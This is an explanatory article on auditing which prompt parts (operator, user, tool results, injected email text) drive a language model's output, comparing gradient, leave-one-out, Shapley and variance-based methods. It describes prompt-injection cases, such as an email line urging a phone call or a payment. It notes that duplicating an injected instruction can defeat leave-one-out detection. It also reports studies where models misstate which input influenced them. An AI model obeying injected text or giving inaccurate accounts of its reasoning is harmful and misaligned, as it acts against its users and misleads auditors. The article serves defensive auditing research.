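# Auditing which parts of a prompt control a language model's behavior

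## Prompt parts, outputs and three meanings of dependence

Prompt attribution measures how much each part of a language model's input contributes to its output. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a chatbot writes its reply by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The input often has several authors: the company behind the product, the customer, and, if it includes a web page or an email, a stranger. When a reply is slanted, or an agent (a model with access to tools such as a mailbox or a bank account) does something unexpected, an auditor wants to know whose words caused it.

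Suppose a company sets up a mail assistant with standing instructions to be brief and never to act on requests that appear inside emails. An employee types "Summarize this email." The email is from a supplier and reports a late delivery. Near the bottom, it also contains an instruction for any AI assistant to tell the reader to phone a certain number about an unpaid invoice. That line is injected content, meaning instructions that a third party places in text the model reads as data.

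### How several authors end up in one input

The software around the model keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The system prompt holds the standing instructions of the operator, the business that deploys the model. User messages hold what the customer types. Tool results hold what came back when the model ran a search or opened a file. Many products also look up relevant documents and paste in passages. Before each model call (one run of the model on one version of the prompt), the software joins all of this into one text, adds special markers where each role begins, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model therefore receives a single sequence, in which the role markers are tokens like any others. Only training can make the model treat text after a tool marker differently from text after a system marker.

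Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built prompts in which up to five sources give incompatible instructions. In one prompt, the operator's policy is to write data field names in camelCase, a configuration file in the same system message requires PascalCase, and the user asks for kebab-case. A tool result contains an instruction to use capitals with underscores, and a saved note from an earlier session contains one to use lower case with underscores. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed the instruction in the tool result.

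A prompt part is any block of the input that the auditor treats as one unit. The auditor has to choose these blocks before the audit starts, because the role markers don't determine them. In the mail example, the whole email could be one part, but deleting it would also remove the delivery news. The model would then have nothing to summarize, and the output would change enormously for reasons unrelated to the injection. Treating the injected line as its own part gives a much more useful comparison, but the auditor must already suspect that line.

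A source has several properties at once, which makes its effect harder to explain. As Laddha and colleagues point out, a system prompt comes first, carries the system role and reads like a policy, and any of the three might explain its effect. They tested this by moving the same words to different places. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, an operator's line at the start of the real system message won 6 to 49 percentage points less often than the same labelled text at the start of a user message, across all 14 models tested. The comparison isn't clean, because the chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system message, next to the operator's line. Still, when an auditor finds that "the system prompt" had little effect, the reason may be where the text was placed.

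### Which source should win, and which one did

The instruction hierarchy is developers' rule for resolving conflicts between sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces it to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues and gives the usual ranking as system messages first, then user messages, then tool outputs. On this view, prompt injection is a tool output overriding the user. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) places conversation history between user messages and tool outputs, and warns that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the conversation. In its example, a tool returns an email that is plain data in one conversation, but the same text amounts to an order to share confidential project details in another.

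The companies' own documents are broadly in line with this. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gave every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the mail example almost exactly: if a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model Claude should take their presence into account but not follow them directly. Anthropic's ranking of operators over users is looser, since operators typically get more trust but users have some entitlements that no operator can override.

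How often the source that *should* win actually does varies a lot from model to model. Laddha and colleagues put an operator's instruction first and a conflicting one from a user, tool or memory note later. Among replies that followed one of the two, the operator's instruction won 6 to 17% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and 12 to 42% on Qwen 3.5. It won 63% and 76% of the time on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to respect the ranking of sources. These are open-weight models tested with mostly one-line instructions, so the figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to the best commercial systems. But they show why an auditor can't infer from a source's rank that it controls the reply.

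An auditor also cannot infer wrongdoing from control. In an example from *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without supplying her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool result then has a large effect on the transfer, as it should, and the user still chose the recipient. Attribution can establish that the tool result affected the transfer, but whether that effect was legitimate depends on what the user authorized, which an auditor cannot determine by measuring the model.

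### Choosing the output score

Every attribution explains a number called the output score, which the auditor has to choose. One option is the log-probability of a fixed response. The auditor chooses a sentence, such as the one telling the reader to phone about the invoice, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. This score is very sensitive to small changes in probability. If the injected line raises the sentence's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the score rises sharply, even though hardly any employee will ever see the sentence.

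The auditor can also record whether the assistant took an action, such as sending a message, and in what fraction of runs. Or the auditor can have a person or a second model read each summary and judge a property of it, such as whether it urges the reader to call.

These can give different answers for the same email. A good summary might report the late delivery and then warn that the email contains a suspicious line with a phone number. The number appears in the summary only because of the injected line, so a score based on the number's log-probability gives that line a large attribution. A score based on sent messages gives the line none. A judged score could give either result, depending on whether the judge's instructions distinguish reporting a request from passing it on.

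The operator's share also depends on how non-answers are counted. The 63% that Laddha and colleagues found for the smaller gpt-oss model counts only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. When they counted every usable reply, including those in which the model took no action, the operator's share fell to 35%.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, note that two free-text replies can recommend the same radiation therapy in different words, so a score based on exact wording will include differences that wouldn't matter to a patient. They also stress that a model usually gives different replies to the same prompt by chance. Comparing one reply before an edit with one reply after it therefore proves very little, and the score has to be computed from many replies or from the probabilities behind them.

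### Slope, removal and variation

With parts and a score in hand, "how much does the output depend on this part?" still has at least three meanings.

An auditor may want to know how steeply the score changes near this exact prompt. The model converts every token into a list of numbers, and the gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each of those numbers. Gradient attribution turns these slopes into one value for each token or part. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but real text can't change by tiny amounts. No word is a hundredth of the way from "summarize" to "translate", so the gradient describes inputs that nobody could type. The gradient can also be close to zero for a part that matters. In the mail example, if the model is almost certain to write a summary, small changes to the employee's request barely affect that certainty, even though deleting the request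 would leave the model with no task.

The second meaning of dependence is the effect of deletion. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output score when the auditor removes one part and keeps the rest. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses this method to detect injections in agents because it directly measures the causal effect of removing a span of text. This meaning is probably closest to what people have in mind when they ask whether the email "made" the assistant do something. But the score applies only to this one prompt, with everything else held in place, and that can mislead. Suppose the model passes on the phone number only when the injected line is present *and* the operator's warning about requests inside emails is missing. In the actual prompt both are present, so the summary contains no phone number. Deleting the injected line changes nothing, so its score is zero, but the number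 appears if the warning is deleted instead. An auditor who looked only at these scores would conclude that the injected line was inert, even though it would work without the warning.

The third meaning is about many prompts. In global sensitivity analysis, the auditor writes alternatives for every part (system prompts with and without the warning, different ways of asking for a summary, emails with and without the injected line), runs the model on combinations of them, and calculates how much of the variation in the score each part accounts for. Here the injected line gets credit because it changes the output whenever the warning is missing. Some of that credit belongs jointly to the line and the warning because they interact, meaning that their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects.

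The drawback is that the answer depends on the input distribution, meaning the list of alternatives and how often each one occurs. If half the system prompts in the study lack the warning, the injected line looks dangerous. But if the operator always includes the warning, the injected line accounts for none of the variation in real use. I don't think any choice of distribution is neutral, so an audit's result is incomplete unless it states which one was used.

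### What access each measurement needs

Gradients require the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, because the calculation runs backward through every layer. People outside the company that owns the model can therefore compute them only if the weights are open. Gradients take little compute, since one forward and one backward pass give a slope for every token at once.

The other two measurements only need the ability to change the prompt and observe the result. If the auditor can get the probabilities of the tokens in a chosen response, one call per version of the prompt is enough. With only the finished text, the auditor has to sample many replies to each version and compare the sets of replies. Removing each part in turn takes one version per part, plus the original. Testing every combination of *n* parts takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> versions, which is 8 for three parts and 1,024 for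 ten. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives the same formula for the number of runs needed for a complete account of a network's internal components. Global analyses therefore rely on samples of the combinations.

Outside auditors may be unable to delete some parts of a prompt because they can't see them. Laddha and colleagues chose open models partly because hosted ones may add system prompts that users cannot see. When a model's probabilities or weights are unavailable, one workaround is to compute attributions with another model. Ahad and colleagues, for instance, used a Llama model to compute attributions for actions that GPT-4o and Claude had produced. Strictly speaking, these scores describe what Llama's probabilities depend on.

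### Why not ask the model?

Models give poor answers when asked which part of the prompt they relied on, although asking takes much less computation than removing parts and rerunning the model. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) checked such answers against removal. They gave eleven frontier models trivia and common-misconception questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to finish with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on. Then they asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four reruns.

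Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The models' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Training on the results of such removals raised four smaller models to between 0.85 and 0.90 for user suggestions. It barely helped two of the three models tested with the information in the system prompt, which is where an auditor of operators would most want it to work.

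Reading the model's reasoning helps when it is available. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight models and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and in about 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, and a trace can mention a hint without indicating that the model used it. Young also had another model judge the reasoning, and it found that about 70% of the traces acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

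Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) give an example of this mistake in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle at a combined six pieces a minute, and added an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored the instruction and correctly answered 1 all five times. When asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, it picked the instruction it had ignored. Removing that instruction changed none of the five answers, while removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five, mostly to 60.

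Their third removal shows that removing part of a prompt can be a misleading test of dependence. It took out the puzzle's size and the working speeds, which left nothing to calculate, yet only one in five answers changed. The model defaulted to small round numbers of hours, usually 1.

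## A three-part prompt worked through with each method

Removing the numbers in the puzzle test gave a misleading result because nobody knew beforehand what Claude would do without them. This example uses an invented agent whose rule is fully known and simple enough to work out by hand, so we can tell which surprises come from the agent and which come from the measurement. None of the agent's numbers come from a real system.

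The agent can pay a supplier from a company's account. The system prompt may contain a ban on payments (S), the user may request a payment (U), and an email in the agent's input may contain an injected line with the same request (J). Each variable is 1 if that part is present and 0 if it isn't. The agent pays if the request appears in the user's message, the injected line, or both, unless the ban is present. The output score Y is 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it doesn't. Each part is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so all eight prompts are equally likely.

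| Ban (S) | User asks (U) | Injected line asks (J) | Payment (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Removing one part from one prompt

The leave-one-out score of a part is a subtraction:

leave-one-out score of part *i* = Y(full prompt) − Y(prompt without part *i*)

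*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the same subtraction, with the log-probability of a fixed response as Y.

In the fourth row, the prompt has no ban and contains two requests for payment, one from the user and one in the injected line. The agent pays. If the user's request is deleted, the agent still pays because the injected line is enough, so the user's request scores 1 − 1 = 0. The injected line also scores 0, because the user's request is enough without it. Deleting both stops the payment, so the two requests each score zero even though together they are the whole reason for it.

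This is redundancy, and it has been a standard example in work on neural networks for years. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) includes a diagram of a tiny network whose output levels off once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output.

Redundancy matters for security because an attacker can create it on purpose. Someone who hides the same instruction in two places in an email can push each copy's leave-one-out score to or near zero while the two copies together still control the agent.

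Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose scoring each part of a prompt by how much information it adds once the rest of the prompt is known. They prove that exact duplicates both score zero, which they want because repetition could otherwise pass for independent support. In their illustration, two people give a traveler the same directions to a café and a third gives different ones. They think a good explanation of the traveler's left turn would credit the first person and give the second almost no credit. That seems reasonable, but if the two pieces of advice are identical, their score gives both zero and leaves the turn unexplained.

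*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes a procedure that can make a related mistake. The procedure uses leave-one-out scores to separate pieces of context that supported the answer from those that only repeated what the model had learned in training. If no piece has a positive score, they all go in the second group. In the fourth row, the procedure would therefore attribute the payment to the model's training, although the agent pays nobody unless the prompt contains a request to pay.

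Deleting the two requests together solves the problem here because the table shows which two belong together. In a long prompt, the auditor would have to guess which parts to pair.

The Shapley value avoids the guessing by considering every group. Start from an empty prompt, add the parts one at a time, and note how much Y changes as each part goes in. Then repeat this for every possible order and average. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula for *d* parts:

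Shapley value of part *i* = (1/*d*!) × the sum, over all *d*! orders, of [Y(parts before *i*, plus *i*) − Y(parts before *i*)]

In the fourth row only the two requests are present, so they can be added in two orders. If the user's request is added first, it raises Y from 0 to 1 and the injected line adds nothing. In the other order, the injected line raises Y from 0 to 1 and the user's request adds nothing. Each request therefore contributes 1/2 on average, and together they account for the payment.

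The last row, where the ban blocks both requests, is closer to the mail assistant whose operator had warned it about instructions inside emails. Leave-one-out gives the ban −1, since deleting it would let the payment through, and gives both requests 0. For the Shapley value there are six orders:

| Order of adding | Change from U | Change from J | Change from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, J, S | +1 | 0 | −1 |
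| J, U, S | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| U, S, J | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| J, S, U | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| S, U, J | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S, J, U | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |

The averages sum to zero, as they should, because the agent pays neither with the full prompt nor with an empty one. The injected line now has a positive score even though no money moved. An auditor looking for attempted attacks would want that, but one who has to explain a payment that did happen might find it confusing.

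The Shapley value also depends on the starting point. If the auditor takes the user's request as given and starts the fourth row from a prompt that already contains it, the injected line changes nothing and its value is 0 instead of 1/2. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> at (1, 1). Each input gets half the credit when the starting point is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the starting point is (1, 0). Both values for the injected line are valid, because 1/2 fairly describes how the payment came about, while 0 is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know whether the email changed what the agent would have done anyway.

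### The slope of a smoothed agent

The strict rule has no gradient, so to use gradients we must first define what it means for a piece of text to be partly present. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gradually reduce tokens' influence through the attention scores, the weights that set how much each token feeds into the others. They note that researchers haven't settled on one way of doing this.

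For the constructed agent it is enough to replace the strict rule with a probability of paying:

P = sigmoid(−4 + 8U + 8J − 16S), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The number inside the brackets is the log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). Without a ban, the log-odds are −4 if nobody asks, 4 if one of the two asks and 12 if both do, which gives probabilities of 0.018, 0.982 and 0.999994. With a ban, the probability is never above 0.018. So this agent behaves almost exactly like the strict one, but its probability has a nonzero slope everywhere.

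For the user's request, the gradient is

∂P/∂U = 8 × P × (1 − P)

With both requests present and no ban, this comes to 8 × 0.0000061, or about 0.00005. Going by that slope, deleting the user's request should lower the probability by 0.00005, but the actual drop is 0.018, over 350 times as much. Deleting both requests lowers the probability from nearly 1 to 0.018, about ten thousand times the drop predicted from the two slopes together. Liaw and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to distrust quick gradient-based scores, which can underestimate the effect of a deletion.

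The cause is saturation. The probability can't rise above 1, so the curve is nearly flat where the agent is nearly certain. The ban has the same problem. Its slope in this prompt is about −0.0001, although adding the ban would stop almost every payment. (Leave-one-out has nothing to report about the ban here, since a part that isn't in the prompt can't be deleted.)

An auditor who used another output score for the same agent and the same prompt would get quite different numbers:

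| Output score | Gradient for U | Fall when U goes | Fall when U and J both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00005 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Log-probability | 0.00005 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Log-odds | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The redundancy disappears in log-odds. Each request contributes 8 whether or not the other is there, and the gradient matches the deletion exactly. An auditor using log-odds would report that the injected line pushed the agent strongly toward payment, while one using probabilities would report that it made almost no difference. Both reports are correct. Probability is the better score if the concern is whether money left the account in this case, while log-odds are better for finding out whether the agent is open to injections at all.

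The middle row may be the most useful in practice, because log-probability is a common choice. Log-probability is very sensitive when the response is unlikely, as in the mail example, but as flat as the probability itself when the response is nearly certain. So taking logarithms doesn't prevent saturation when the model was almost sure to give the audited response, which is often true if the auditor picks the response the model actually gave.

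Log-odds work perfectly here only because the formula adds up the three parts before converting the sum to a probability. They may not work as well in a real network. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested an image classifier called Inception by brightening pictures step by step from black to normal. The final probability flattened out, as expected, but so did the raw score from which the network computes it and the outputs of layers in the middle. The proposed explanation is that a feature's gradient shrinks once the network has learned that feature well and the input is far from any borderline case. If that is right, gradients are least informative where the model is most confident.

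One remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a path from an empty prompt to the full one instead of taking only the slope at the end. If both requests are turned up together from 0 to 1, the log-odds climb from −4 to 12 and pass through the steep middle of the curve. Each request then gets half of the total rise in probability, or 0.491, which is also its Shapley value for this prompt. Shrikumar and colleagues accept that the method deals with saturation, but warn that it needs more computation and can still mislead. The result also depends on the starting point. If the user's request is there from the beginning, the injected line's share falls from 0.491 to 0.018.

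### Dividing up the variance

The global analysis uses all eight prompts and looks for what makes Y differ between them.

The strict agent pays in three prompts out of eight, so the mean of Y is 3/8. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64. The variance decomposition splits that into one piece for each part and one for each combination of parts:

Var(Y) = V<sub>S</sub> + V<sub>U</sub> + V<sub>J</sub> + V<sub>SU</sub> + V<sub>SJ</sub> + V<sub>UJ</sub> + V<sub>SUJ</sub>

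A single part's piece is the variance of two averages of Y, one for each value of that part. The agent pays in 3/4 of the prompts without the ban and in none of the prompts with it. Both figures are 3/8 from the mean, so V<sub>S</sub> = (3/8)<sup>2</sup> = 9/64. The agent pays in half the prompts where the user asks (those without the ban) and in a quarter of the prompts where the user doesn't. Both averages are 1/8 from the mean, so V<sub>U</sub> = 1/64. The injected line has the same effect in the rule as the user's request, so V<sub>J</sub> is also 1/64.

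The piece for a pair measures the effect of the two parts together beyond their separate effects. For the ban and the user's request, the four averages are 1 (no ban, user asks), 1/2 (no ban, user doesn't ask), and 0 in both cases with the ban. Their variance is 11/64. Subtracting the 9/64 and 1/64 already counted for the two parts separately leaves V<sub>SU</sub> = 1/64, and V<sub>SJ</sub> is the same. For the two requests, the averages are 1/2 in three cases and 0 in the fourth, with a variance of 3/64, so V<sub>UJ</sub> = 3/64 − 2/64 = 1/64. The single and pair pieces add up to 14/64, and the remaining 1/64 of the total variance is V<sub>SUJ</sub>, the piece for all three parts together.

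The first-order index is a part's own piece as a share of the variance:

first-order index of *i* = V<sub>*i*</sub> / Var(Y)

This gives 9/15 = 0.60 for the ban and 1/15 = 0.067 for each request. The requests matter more than a reader might conclude from those figures alone, since the agent never pays unless somebody asks. A request's effect depends heavily on the other two parts, so it is modest on average over those parts, but in some prompts it determines whether the agent pays.

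The total index includes the interactions:

total index of *i* = (the sum of all pieces that involve *i*) / Var(Y)

For the ban this is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/15 = 0.80, and for each request (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/15 = 0.267. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) also describes the numerator as the variance expected to remain if every other input were known. For the injected line, knowing S and U settles the outcome unless there is no ban and the user hasn't asked, which happens in a quarter of prompts. In those prompts Y is a coin toss with variance 1/4, so the expected remaining variance is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or 4/64, the same total as before.

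The first-order indices sum to 0.73 because they leave out interactions. The total indices sum to 1.33 because they count each interaction once for every part involved. An auditor who wants shares that sum to one can use the Shapley effect, which applies the averaging over orders to variance instead of to a single output. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) point out that dividing one prediction among the parts explains that prediction, while dividing variance among them gives a global index.

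When the parts vary independently, we can use a shortcut from Owen and Prieur's *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) and divide every interaction equally among the parts involved.

Shapley effect of *i* = (the sum, over all pieces that involve *i*, of the piece divided by its number of parts) / Var(Y)

The ban gets 9 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 10.33 of the 15 units, and each request gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.33.

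| Part | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (S) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.689 |
| User's request (U) | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.156 |
| Injected line (J) | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.156 |
| Sum | 0.73 | 1.33 | 1 |

With independent parts, the Shapley effect always lies between the other two. It is convenient for ranking, but it doesn't show whether a part acts alone or through combinations with other parts. The request's Shapley effect of 0.156 could come from either, but the gap between its other two values, 0.067 and 0.267, shows that it acts mostly through combinations.

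The choice of output score matters as much here as it did for slopes. Francom and Nachtsheim warn that taking the logarithm of the output substantially changes how to interpret these indices. The requests interact with the ban when the score is payments, but no parts interact when it is the smoothed agent's log-odds. The ban then contributes 64 to the variance and each request contributes 16, so the first-order index, total index and Shapley effect coincide, at 0.667 for the ban and 0.167 for each request.

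### Making injections rare

Fewer than half of all emails contain an attack, so a probability of 1/2 for the injected line is unrealistic. We can instead assume the line appears in 1 prompt in 100, with the agent and everything else unchanged.

The agent now pays in 25.25% of prompts, and the variance of Y is 0.2525 × 0.7475 = 0.1887. The injected line still matters only when there is no ban and the user hasn't asked, which is still a quarter of prompts. But within that quarter Y is no longer a fair coin toss. It is 1 with probability 0.01, and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The injected line's total index is therefore

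(1/4 × 0.0099) / 0.1887 = 0.013

It was 0.267 before, so it has fallen by a factor of about 20 without any change in how the agent responds to injections.

| Share of prompts with an injection | Total index, ban | Total index, user's request | Total index, injected line | Cases in which a present injection decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1/4 |
| 1/10 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1/4 |
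| 1/100 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.013 | 1/4 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.0013 | 1/4 |

The user's request rises from 0.267 to 0.66 for the same reason. Without injections, the user is nearly always the only one making a request.

The last column doesn't change. With injections at 1 in 100, 10,000 prompts would contain about 100 injected lines. A ban would block around 50 of them, and in another 25 cases the user would have asked for the payment anyway. The remaining 25 would each cause a payment that nobody at the company wanted. Owen and Prieur describe a small total index as a sign that a variable is unimportant. That rule is sensible for an engineer deciding which uncertain measurement to improve first, but it could be disastrous for an auditor looking for a security hole.

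Mathematicians who study yes/no functions use two definitions of influence that differ in this same way. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, calls an input pivotal if flipping it would change the output, and defines its influence as the probability that it is pivotal. For the injected line, that probability is 1/4. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005), in *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, redraw the input's value from its distribution instead of flipping it. If the input is 1 with probability *p*, their version equals the flipping version times 4*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1/2, this factor is 1, so the two definitions agree. When *p* is 0.01, it is about 0.04, because a new draw nearly always gives "no injection" again.

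The same product explains the total index. For any part that is either present or absent, independently of the rest,

total index = *p*(1 − *p*) × (the average squared change in Y from adding the part) / Var(Y)

The average in the middle is taken over contexts, or settings of the other parts. In each context, the change from adding the part equals the leave-one-out score of the prompt that contains it. The total index therefore averages leave-one-out scores over a population of prompts and scales the result by how often the part varies. A single leave-one-out score describes only one prompt, while the total index describes the population and can hide a rare prompt in which one line determines the output. An auditor who reports the total index of an injection should probably also report the middle factor, since it doesn't shrink as attacks become rarer.

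*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) says that the usefulness of these variance-based indices depends on their staying stable under reasonable changes in the assumed distribution. The injected line's index in this example fails that test badly.

### Parts that arrive together

The three parts have been independent so far, but in a log of real prompts they might not be. An employee who reads an email asking for a payment may well type a request for the same payment, so the two requests tend to appear together.

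In the extreme case, the user's request for payment is present exactly when the injected line in the email is. If we also change the agent so that it ignores emails and pays only when the user asks and there is no ban, the injected line has no effect on whether it pays. The line's Shapley effect is still 2/9 (0.222), the same as that of the user's request and higher than the 0.156 it had when the agent obeyed it.

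The calculation is correct, but the Shapley effect is based on how well each part predicts the outcome, and in this log the email predicts payments exactly as well as the user's request does. Owen and Prieur prove that two inputs that determine each other always get equal Shapley effects. They consider this reasonable because the output can be written as a function of either input. It is reasonable for predicting outputs, but it gives the wrong answer about whose words the agent acted on. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists a related limitation, that Shapley effects can't distinguish an interaction between inputs from a statistical dependence between them.

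First-order indices have the same problem, because averaging payments over logged prompts that contain the injected line also picks up the effect of the user's request. Lamboni (2026) notes in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* that the Shapley effect is also no longer guaranteed to lie between the first-order and total indices. Instead of relying on the log, the auditor can build some prompts where the request appears only in the email and others where it appears only in the user's message. These show right away that the email doesn't affect the new agent's behavior.

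### Running all eight

Three parts, each either present or absent, make eight combinations, so the auditor can run the agent on all of them. For the strict agent, eight model calls fill in the first table, and the scores based on it require only arithmetic.

With a complete table, an auditor can also change the input distribution without running the model again. The agent's response to each prompt doesn't depend on how common that prompt is, so the calculation for rare injections reused the same eight outcomes with new weights. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend a similar approach for slow scientific simulations, in which analysts fit a fast statistical stand-in once and then rerun the analysis under several input distributions. If an auditor publishes the eight outcomes along with the indices, a bank that sees one injection in a thousand emails and a public help desk that sees one in twenty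 can each calculate their own indices. They need new model calls only when the text of a part changes, for example if the operator rewords the ban.

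## Randomization tests of saliency maps and the dispute over them

Anyone can check a gradient for the payment agent against the agent's rule, but researchers who computed gradients for image classifiers in the 2010s had no such rule. They displayed the results as saliency maps, pictures in which each pixel's color or brightness shows its attribution, and often let visual appeal guide their choice of method. If the map for a photo of a bird highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some methods would have highlighted the bird even if the classifier had learned nothing.

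### From slopes to maps

The simplest saliency map shows the plain gradient, the slope of a class score (such as the score for "junco", a small bird) with respect to each pixel. Most other methods try to fix the gradient's visual noise or its saturation, the flatness that hid both payment requests in the smoothed agent.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output for each picture is an average of the original model's outputs for nearby pictures. This doesn't hold if the software averages the gradients' absolute values instead.

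Many image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As Guided Backpropagation calculates slopes backward through these units, it also replaces every negative slope with zero. The maps look cleaner, but their numbers are no longer the slopes of the classifier's score.

Integrated gradients, the remedy for saturation in the payment example, here follows a straight path from a baseline picture *x*′ to the actual picture *x*. If *f* is the class score, pixel *i* receives

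IG<sub>*i*</sub> = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> at the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual picture. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging over 20 to 300 steps, computing a separate gradient at each.

The method's main attraction is completeness, which means that the scores sum to the difference in output between the picture and the baseline:

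sum of all IG<sub>*i*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

To see why, let *g*(α) be the class score at each point on the path. By the chain rule, the slope of *g* is the sum over all pixels of (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) times the score's slope with respect to that pixel. Adding up the slope of *g* from α = 0 to α = 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), the difference in output. That is why the two payment requests' shares added up to the whole rise in the probability of paying. A curved path between the same two pictures would give the same total but could divide it differently among the pixels.

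### Choosing the baseline

For images, the usual baseline is an all-black picture. The factor (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) is then zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel scores zero however much the classifier relied on it. Other baselines include a blurred copy of the picture and the average training image, which is a uniform gray for the ImageNet photo collection. Researchers can also repeat the calculation with many training images as baselines and average the results.

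The choice of baseline can matter more than the details of the method. Sarpong and Commey, citing Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, report that a zero baseline and an average baseline can give most features opposite signs for the same model and input. As with the payment agent's starting points, both results are valid if the study states its baseline. Without that information, readers can't interpret the map's signs.

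### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested the saliency methods by replacing a classifier's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether the maps changed. In Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, they started at the output layer and randomized each layer in turn until no learned weights remained, recomputing the maps along the way. In a separate version, they randomized a single layer and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

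In another test, they randomly shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new pictures. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining how pictures relate to labels. In their example, a map that stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans doesn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

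They compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels by importance. They calculated it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For the ImageNet pictures, they also used two measures of visual similarity, one based on local structure and one on edge directions.

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on random labels |
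|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM (gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs scrambled, object still visible | Signs change, object still visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

The best-known result is for Guided Backpropagation. Its maps stayed the same while the network's weights were randomized, so they could not have revealed a fault in the network. Adebayo and colleagues connect this to a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that the method seems to partly reconstruct the input image.

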